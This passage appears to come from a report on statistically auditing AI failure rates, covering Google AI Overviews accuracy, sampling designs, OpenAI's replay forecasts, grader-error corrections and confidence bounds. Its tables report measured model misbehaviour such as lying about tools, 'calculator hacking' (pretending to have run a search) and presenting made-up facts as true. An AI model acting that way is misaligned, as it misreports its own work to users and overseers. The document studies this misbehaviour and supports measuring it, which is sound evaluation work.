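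Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi could assess only 1,609 overviews, so the February figure rests on far fewer than 4,326 answers. If a search showed no overview, the software retried several times, and Oumi analysed only overviews whose citations linked to passages it could locate. Of the 1,609 answers, 1,472 were correct and 137 were wrong. Only 158 questions allowed a direct comparison between the two rounds, and on those the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. Some of the difference between 85% and 91% may therefore come from a change in which questions Oumi could assess.

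A third group looked at whether the pages an overview cites support what it says. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into separate factual claims. The published figures differ in almost every respect that matters to an auditor:

| Published rate | What counts as a failure | Unit | Population |
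|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 7 million | Content that breaks Google's policies | Unique query | Queries that produced an overview, 2024 |
| 9% | A wrong answer to the question asked | Overview | Benchmark questions with an overview Oumi could assess, February 2026 |
| 11.0% | A claim that the cited pages do not support | Claim | Overviews on trending queries, spring 2026 |
| 58.1% | At least one such claim | Overview | The same overviews |

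Google's figure and Oumi's could both be right. If 7 million different queries each produced an overview and 9% of the overviews were wrong, 630,000 would be wrong. Google's figure implies that, on average, fewer than one of them would break its content policies. One overview in Oumi's test gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, which is an error but breaks no content policy.

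Counting unique queries also affects the result. A query that a million people type counts once, so a bad overview on a popular topic would barely change Google's rate however many people saw it. Xu and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in their own data, where overviews appeared on 13.7% of all queries but on 16.0% after they removed repeats. Because Google may write a new overview each time, even seconds apart, the same query can get a right answer and then a wrong one. An auditor who wants to know what users see should count each display of an overview separately.

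The last two rows of the table describe the same overviews in different units. With about 13 claims per overview and 11.0% of claims unsupported, 78% of overviews of average length would contain at least one unsupported claim if claims failed independently. The observed 58.1% is lower, partly because unsupported claims cluster and partly because overviews vary in length. The 11.0% may be too high because Xu and colleagues didn't check social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

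Oumi's figure for unsupported claims was 33%, three times as high as Xu and colleagues'. Oumi compared each claim with the passages the overview linked to, whereas Xu and colleagues searched the full text of the cited pages, which gave them more chances to find support. The two analyses also used different queries, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition of "unsupported" and how much from the population.

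These figures are easy to confuse with one that Google has published for Gemini 3, which is only one component of AI Overviews. The Star reports that in Google's own analysis, the model by itself gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results.

### Fifty million errors an hour

The New York Times report also estimated that Google serves tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate is based on the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles each year. With an error rate of 9 per cent, 5 trillion searches would produce 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. TechSpot put the number above 57 million, which matches an error rate of one in ten. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gave up to 225 billion a year, or about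 26 million an hour, which would follow if only half of all searches showed an overview.

The estimate of 51 million an hour depends on two assumptions. One is that every search shows an overview, which is false, as Ortiz (2026) points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, the rate that Xu and colleagues found, the estimate would drop to about 7 million. That correction isn't reliable, because their rate comes from trending queries, just over half of which were about sport. Trending queries are no more representative of searches in general than a benchmark is.

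The other assumption is that ordinary searches resemble the benchmark, so that the 9% failure rate applies to them too. Only 4,198 of the 55,393 trending queries (7.6%) were phrased as questions, although those were far more likely to produce an overview (64.7%, against 9.5% for the rest). The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* argues that SimpleQA makes the failure rate look worse than it is, because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. But the benchmark also excludes some hard questions, those whose answers change over time. In late 2025 a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and got an overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death. SimpleQA wouldn't include a question about such recent news. The failure rate on real searches could therefore be higher or lower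 than 9%.

Google objected that the study used an old benchmark full of errors, relied on one AI to grade another, and didn't reflect what people search for. Webb answers the complaint about errors by noting that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version differ by no more than about 3%. Oumi checked a small sample of the automated grades by hand. Google's point about real searches is stronger. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called it "somewhat valid" in Ortiz's article, but added that outside evaluations are crucial and that researchers can test the product only through its ordinary interface.

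The benchmark may not reflect real searches, and Google hasn't said how often overviews are wrong on those. In 2024 the company said it had evaluated overviews on samples of typical user queries, but it reported only that they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages shown in search results. It gave no accuracy figure for either.

In SORT form, the missing question is how many of the Google searches that display an AI Overview each month display one that gives a wrong answer. Google can draw a sample from its records of real searches, which outside researchers don't have.

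## Drawing a representative sample of use

Google's records of real searches are an example of a sampling frame, the list of cases from which an auditor draws a sample. A case missing from the frame can't be selected, so the auditor learns nothing about it, even from a perfectly random sample. Companies own most of the frames that come closest to real use, so outsiders often have to use a substitute.

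### Five sampling frames

| Frame | Who can draw from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | The company that runs the model, and anyone it lets in | Users who opt out, private modes, often business customers |
| Deployer's logs | A business that builds the model into its own product | Every other product that uses the same model |
| Donated or public conversations | Anyone | People who would not share their chats, recent habits, most work by agents |
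| User panel | Researchers who can recruit volunteers | People who refuse to join, chats that members hold back, very rare failures |
| Constructed test set | Anyone who can write or obtain questions | Situations the authors did not think of, and how common each question is in use |

Even a provider's own logs have gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats (conversations that users do not want saved), employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API through which other companies use the models. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with files attached.

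Gaps like these matter if the missing conversations fail at a different rate. Suppose the frame covers 70% of conversations and 0.5% of those fail. If the other 30% fail equally often, the overall failure rate is also 0.5%, but if 2% of them fail, it is 0.95%. A larger sample from the same frame would not reveal the difference.

A deployer's logs cover less than a provider's, but an auditor can use them to answer questions that can't be answered from the provider's logs. The shop with the refund chatbot can check whether a customer who got a wrong answer later received the money, whereas the company that supplies the model sees only the conversation. An auditor working for the shop can get access through the shop.

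A panel can follow the same people across several companies' chatbots, but it is usually too small to catch rare failures. If 1,000 members each have 20 conversations in a month, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear.

The best-known public sampling frame in this field is WildChat, a set of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about 67% of the conversations in a random subset had at most two user messages. In 3%, the user only said hello.

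The law does not yet settle how to use these frames. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release but, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out, does not specify a method of analysis.

### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every case in the frame has the same chance of selection, so the sample's failure rate directly estimates the frame's. The shop's chatbot misstated the rules in 200 of 10,000 refund conversations, or 2%. A random sample of 600 of those conversations would contain about 12 failures, which is also 2%.

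This design can select too few conversations from small groups. If 1,000 of the shop's conversations are in Spanish and 9,000 in English, the sample will include only about 60 in Spanish. An auditor who wants to compare the languages can instead draw a stratified sample, dividing the frame into groups (strata) and taking a separate random sample from each. If the auditor reviews 300 conversations in each language and finds 3 failures in English and 33 in Spanish, the failure rates are 1% and 11%. A sample with only 60 Spanish conversations would have shown this difference much less clearly.

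Combining the two samples gives 36 failures in 600 conversations, or 6%, which is three times too high. Spanish conversations make up half of the sample but only a tenth of use. To correct for this, the auditor weights each conversation by the inverse of its selection probability. Each English conversation had a 300 in 9,000, or 1 in 30, chance of selection, so each one reviewed represents 30. Each Spanish conversation had a 300 in 1,000 chance, so each one reviewed represents about 3.33.

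**estimated failures = (3 × 30) + (33 × 3.33) = 90 + 110 = 200**

That is 2% of 10,000, the correct rate. The same method works for any number of strata, or for cases that each have a different probability of selection. It adds up 1 ÷ (selection probability) for every failure in the sample. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It requires every case in the frame to have a known chance of selection above zero.

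An auditor can't weight a collection of failure reports in this way, because the reporting probabilities are unknown.

Selection probabilities also depend on the unit of use. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages, so a conversation with 30 messages had 30 times as many chances of selection as a conversation with one. This works for estimating a failure rate per reply. An auditor who wanted a rate per conversation would have to give each message sampled from the longer conversation a thirtieth of the weight, or sample whole conversations instead.

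### Screening first, reviewing second

Serious failures are often so rare that a simple random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, they would read an average of 200 conversations for every failure they found. Two-phase sampling reduces this waste. The auditor first runs a quick test on a large number of cases, then uses the results to decide how many cases with each result to send for careful review.

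Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 conversations and flags 10,000 as suspicious. Reviewers then read a random sample of 500 flagged conversations and another of 2,000 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Selection probability | 1 in 20 | 1 in 495 | |
| Failures found | 200 | 2 | 202 |
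| Estimated failures | 200 × 20 = 4,000 | 2 × 495 = 990 | 4,990 |

The estimated failure rate is 4,990 in 1,000,000, or 0.5%. If the million conversations were themselves a random sample from 50 million, every weight would be 50 times as large, but the rate would be the same.

An auditor who reviewed only the flagged conversations could not reach this estimate. Failures make up 40% of those conversations, about 80 times the estimated rate. Scaling up to all the flagged conversations gives 4,000 failures, or 0.4% of the full million, but using that as the overall rate assumes that the classifier missed nothing. It missed about 990 failures, a fifth of the total. A critic could quote 40% and a developer 0.4% from the same 500 reviews.

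The 0.4% could also be much further from the truth. If reviewers had found 20 failures among the 2,000 unflagged conversations instead of two, the estimate would be 13,900 failures, or 1.39%. Someone who read only flagged conversations wouldn't notice the difference. Reviewing both groups but forgetting the weights would also give the wrong rate, since 202 failures in 2,500 reviews is 8.1%.

The correct estimate is imprecise because 990 of its failures are extrapolated from two conversations. Each unflagged failure that reviewers find adds 495 to the estimated total. If 0.1% of unflagged conversations are failures, a sample of 2,000 has about a one in seven chance of containing none, which would give an estimate of 4,000, and about the same chance of containing four or more, which would give an estimate of at least 5,980. A standard 95% confidence interval for the number of unflagged failures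 runs from about 120 to about 3,600.

Two-phase sampling is still much more precise than simple random sampling. A simple random sample of 2,500 conversations would typically miss the true number of failures by about 1,400, compared with about 730 for the two-phase design. Matching the two-phase design would take more than 9,000 reviews. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so an auditor with more money should spend most of it there. Reviewing 8,000 unflagged conversations instead of 2,000 would halve that group's uncertainty.

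### How OpenAI has sampled real use

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate also relied on automated detection of rare cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that was right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. When events are this rare, small changes in measurement can shift the result considerably, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially.

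OpenAI estimated that the share of responses that did not fully meet its standards in real conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%, but it did not publish the rates before and after. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. The company did publish absolute scores from a test of more than 1,000 such conversations, in which 91% of the new model's responses met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. But it had chosen those conversations because they were difficult, and it said the error rates did not represent average use.

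Williams and colleagues went further and published absolute failure rates. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave before its release, and they did it by replaying old conversations:

1. They drew a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model.
2. They kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
3. They had the new model write the next reply.
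4. They used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
5. After the release, they graded a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compared the rates.

The study used about 200,000 conversations from each of three deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The forecasts for the first releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release and revised them afterwards, but before they had looked at the real results. Some of those forecasts were very good and others were poor:

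| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the three forecast releases. When the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts.

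The main hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than assuming they would equal GPT-5.2's. On average, however, it did not. Many rates had hardly changed, so the assumption was hard to beat. Replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before a release.

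The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often as predicted. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the replay software. The software was the main source of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the old conversations were a fairly good guide to the new ones.

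Replay is harder for agents, because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the two models, but OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and the report doesn't state how many flags either model received, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

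Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll did this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models, and their estimates were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. For six kinds of failure connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, which fits WildChat's lack of such work. Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they work at OpenAI and could see the real rates. Nobody has shown that WildChat works equally well for other companies' models.

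All of these samples are likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million will miss it about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the bias, as the weights do in the two-phase example.

### Why a benchmark is a convenience sample

Most published scores for AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a teaching chapter, observes that people almost never care about those particular items and report the score because they expect it to generalise. But a benchmark is usually a convenience sample, made up of questions its developers could easily find, write or grade, and the probability that any given question was selected is unknown. Without those probabilities, the results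 can't be weighted to estimate how a model performs across a population of real uses.

Statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*).

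Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. Its generalized accuracy, across the population the questions came from, is uncertain because a different 200 questions would probably produce a slightly different score, typically about two percentage points higher or lower. If a model's answers vary, running it several times on each question makes both estimates more precise, but it cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

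Confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chooses between them based on a small gap in benchmark accuracy may be paying for a difference that would disappear with new questions.

Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, not the full range of real use. Oumi's 9% error rate for AI Overviews, for example, might hold for other questions in the style of SimpleQA but not for ordinary searches. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of similar questions, which may not be true if it is a convenience sample.

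In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a model to score well just because the answers were in its training data, but it does not make the questions more representative of actual use.

Questions taken from real use can be unrepresentative too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on Production Benchmarks, a set built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were handling badly. OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

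### Privacy and changes in use

The best sampling frames are closed mainly because developers usually can't show users' conversations to outside researchers. In OpenAI's replay study, software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis, and the researchers published only aggregate results. An outside auditor could accept similar limits by writing the sampling plan and grading instructions, then having the provider carry them out and return the counts for each stratum. The auditor would need some way to check that the provider had followed the plan. If the auditor chose the random numbers used to select conversations, the provider at least couldn't pick favourable ones.

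Consent is harder to deal with because users who refuse to share their data may talk about different things from those who agree. Weighting cannot correct for this unless the auditor knows something about the missing conversations.

A sample also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, weekly rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Part of this variation may come from changes in the instructions that OpenAI gives its models, rather than from users. An auditor who wants a rate for the year should spread the sample over the year, while one who wants to forecast next month's rate may do better with the most recent conversations.

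The measuring tools also change. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software so much that they were no longer comparable with the new measurements.

When only the mix of uses changes, an auditor can reweight the old results. If the share of the shop's refund conversations in Spanish rose from 10% to 30%, the overall failure rate would double from 2% to 4%, even though the chatbot was no worse in either language. The auditor could calculate the new rate from the old reviews if the failure rates of 1% and 11% still held. But if the shop also let the chatbot pay out refunds itself, the auditor would need a new sample, because the old conversations would contain no payments to the wrong customer.

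## Grading the sample and estimating the rate

Once an auditor has a representative sample, a grader decides which outputs are failures. The grader may be a person or, for samples of many thousands, another language model. Graders miss some failures and wrongly flag some sound outputs. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs it passes.

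### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's flags include the failures it catches and the sound outputs it flags by mistake:

**observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the correction:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

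Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of 10,000 outputs. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. So about 114 of the outputs are failures, and the grader catches about 102 of them. It also wrongly flags about 198 (2%) of the 9,886 sound outputs. About two-thirds of the 300 flags are therefore wrong, even though the grader is right about 98% of the time.

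Lee and colleagues show that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate. With this grader, it is too high when fewer than one output in six is a failure and too low when more are. Most audits concern failures much rarer than that, so false alarms are usually the larger problem.

### When the correction breaks down

When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 99% instead of 98%, the same 3% flag rate would imply a true failure rate of 2.2%. At 97% the implied rate would be zero, and at 96% it would be negative, which is impossible. A negative result means that the grader flagged fewer outputs than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce, so either the assumed specificity is wrong or the sample produced fewer flags by chance.

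Auditors have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also graded, and those estimates have errors. Suppose people check 1,000 sound outputs and 200 failures to measure the grader in the example. If the auditor treats the resulting estimates as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.5%. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that also includes the uncertainty about the grader, which runs from 0% to 2.1%. Grading more outputs by machine would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-checked set.

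The formula also fails when its denominator is close to zero. This denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags have nothing to do with the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for two language models that graded answers to exam questions with a known answer key:

| Grader | Model that wrote the answers | J in mathematics | J in biology |
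|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The grader in the worked example has a J of 0.88, better than any of these. Dividing by Mistral Large's J of 0.09 would magnify every error in the observed rate elevenfold, and the confidence interval for that J includes zero, so the model may have been no better than chance on those answers. Neither grader is among the strongest current models, and graders do better on easier tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a J of 0.84.

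Fiedler's table also shows that a grader's error rates can change with the model it grades, so an auditor who measures the grader once and reuses the result can misestimate failure rates. Suppose two chatbots both fail 5% of the time. The grader catches 90% of failures from each, but it wrongly flags 2% of the first chatbot's correct answers and 4% of the second's. In total, it flags 6.4% of the first chatbot's answers and 8.3% of the second's. If the auditor corrects both with the first chatbot's error rates, the second appears to fail 7.2% of the time. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing a correction like this ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

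If a grader flags nothing, correcting the observed failure rate still gives zero, however many failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model grader that monitored transaction agents in real use and detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. On one set of conversations, it reported no defects. If such a grader flagged one case in ten, the true failure rate might be anywhere from 29% to 56%, although the paper offers this range only as a rough illustration.

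### Combining human and machine grades

Auditors can avoid dividing by J if people grade a random part of the sample. Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate that people find there and uses the machine grades to adjust for luck in which outputs they happened to check:

**estimate = human failure rate in the subset + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the subset)**

Here λ is a weight, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose the grader flags 300 of 10,000 outputs, or 3.0%. People check another 1,000 random outputs and find 12 failures, or 1.2%. The grader flags 32 of those 1,000, or 3.2%. This is slightly more than its rate on the 10,000, so the failure rate people found is probably a little high too. With a λ of 0.3, the estimate is 1.2% + 0.3 × (3.0% − 3.2%) = 1.14%. The grader's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because they raise or lower both flag rates by the same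 amount on average.

The original method set λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For the grader in the example, the choice makes a big difference:

| Method, with 1,000 human checks | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 0.55 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.48 |
| Human checks alone, ignoring the machine grades | 0.34 |
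| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.3) | 0.29 |

The correction formula does worse here than ignoring the machine grades. PPI++ does better than either, but only by the equivalent of about 370 extra human checks. With a more specific grader, one that raised false alarms on only 0.1% of sound outputs, the 1,000 human checks would be as informative as about 3,900. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with poor graders.

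Lee and colleagues still prefer the correction formula, because it works when the human-checked outputs have a different mix of successes and failures from the audit sample, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased then. An auditor who can get new human checks on a random part of the sample should therefore use PPI++. One who has only an older set of checked outputs has to use the formula and hope that the grader's error rates are the same on the audit sample.

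### Double-checking only the suspicious outputs

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that auditors choose which cases to check without regard to earlier results. Having people review only the outputs that the grader flagged violates this assumption and leaves out the failures that the grader missed.

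In the running example, reviewers who re-examined only the 300 flagged outputs would confirm about 102 failures and report a failure rate of 1.0% instead of the true 1.1%. The error is small because the grader catches 90% of failures. With a grader that catches only 20%, the reported rate would be a fifth of the true one. A critic who re-examined only the outputs the grader had passed would add missed failures without removing any false alarms, and so could only raise the rate.

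Reviewing only flagged outputs also makes the grader look better than it is. Every failure that the reviewers confirm is one that the grader flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Adding a random 100 unflagged outputs hardly helps, because only about one in 850 is a failure and the sample will probably contain none. The auditor needs two-phase sampling, with a large sample of unflagged outputs. The reviewers should not see the grader's verdicts, which could influence their own.

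### A margin of error for small rates

Even with a perfect grader, a sample gives only an estimate of the failure rate. The textbook 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of cases. This formula works poorly when failures are few. For three failures in 1,000 cases, it gives 0.3% ± 0.34%, an interval that includes negative rates. For no failures, it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the auditor could be certain that the system never fails.

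The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids both problems. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing as few failures as the auditor found, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of containing as many. For three failures in 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. It tends to be slightly wider than necessary, which is acceptable in a safety audit.

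For a sample with no failures, the auditor needs only an upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

**no failures in n cases: the rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence**

If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 cases, the rate is probably below 0.1%. Google gave a rate of one in 7 million for policy violations in AI Overviews. To show similarly that the rate is below that figure, reviewers would have to check 21 million queries and find no violations. At a minute per query, that would take nearly 200 years of full-time work.

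*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a test of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, in which researchers found no cases of a behaviour called misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result doesn't rule out a rate of up to 0.11%, or about one run in 930.

The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it catches only 20% of them, 3,000 unflagged cases bound the failure rate at 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If it cannot recognise a particular kind of failure, a sample with no flags provides no bound on that kind.

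The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Williams and colleagues measured some very low failure rates with a language-model grader, such as 15.9 per 100,000 replies. If the grader's false-alarm rate were one in 10,000, false alarms would make up more than half of those flags. To rule out a false-alarm rate that high, people would have to check 30,000 sound replies and find no false alarms. Checking the few flags directly, along with a random sample of the other replies, takes much less work.

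### Several conversations from the same user

All of these intervals assume that the cases are independent. Conversations from the same user usually aren't, because people return to the same topics and tend to phrase their requests similarly. Failures also cluster on particular inputs. In Kelly and colleagues' tests for *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a small share of the values filled into the same problems accounted for a large share of the failures.

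Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each user contributes m conversations, and the correlation between the results of two conversations from the same user is ρ, then:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect. For ten conversations from each of 100 users, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 conversations carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. If none of the 1,000 contained a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.84% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.3% it would give if the conversations were independent.

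Collecting more conversations from the same users soon adds little information. If the correlation between conversations from the same user is 0.2, 100 users can never provide more information than 500 independent conversations, no matter how many conversations each user has. An auditor with a fixed budget will usually learn more by recruiting more users and reading fewer conversations from each.

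When a sample contains failures, an auditor can instead use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of cases and recalculates the rate each time. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this 10,000 times with 82 scientific papers, keeping all the comments on a paper together and varying the grader's sensitivity and specificity at the same time. The bootstrap doesn't work for a sample without failures, because every redraw would also have none. In that case, the auditor needs the design effect, with a correlation taken from earlier data.

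### How far would a car have to drive?

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied such bounds to self-driving cars. The United States had roughly 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

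Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. Estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events. At the human rate, that means about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale, since some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles. Companies now have far larger fleets on public roads, which makes some comparisons possible after release, but the calculation still applies to any failure that is rare relative to the amount of testing.

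A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the better question is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence.

Suppose a system fails either once in 1,000 uses or once in 100,000, and an auditor initially thinks the two rates equally likely. After 3,000 clean cases, the probability of the worse rate falls to about 5%. If earlier evidence had already lowered it to 10%, the same test would reduce it to about 0.6%. The conclusion therefore depends on the strength of the earlier evidence as well as the test result. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach. The approach also shifts much of the argument to the starting probability,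 which a developer and a critic may disagree about.

### Forecasting from near misses

If failures are too rare to appear in a test, an auditor can measure how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the failure each time someone asks it. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.1% and still get a safe answer every time the auditor tries it.

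The method forecasts how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set of queries. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The points often lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

In the following invented example, an auditor has tested 1,000 queries:

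| The riskiest query in | Chance that it produces the failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4, or 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.27, or 5.4% | Forecast |

The exponent falls from 4 to 3 in the test. A straight line means the exponent keeps shrinking to three-quarters of its size with each tenfold increase in queries.

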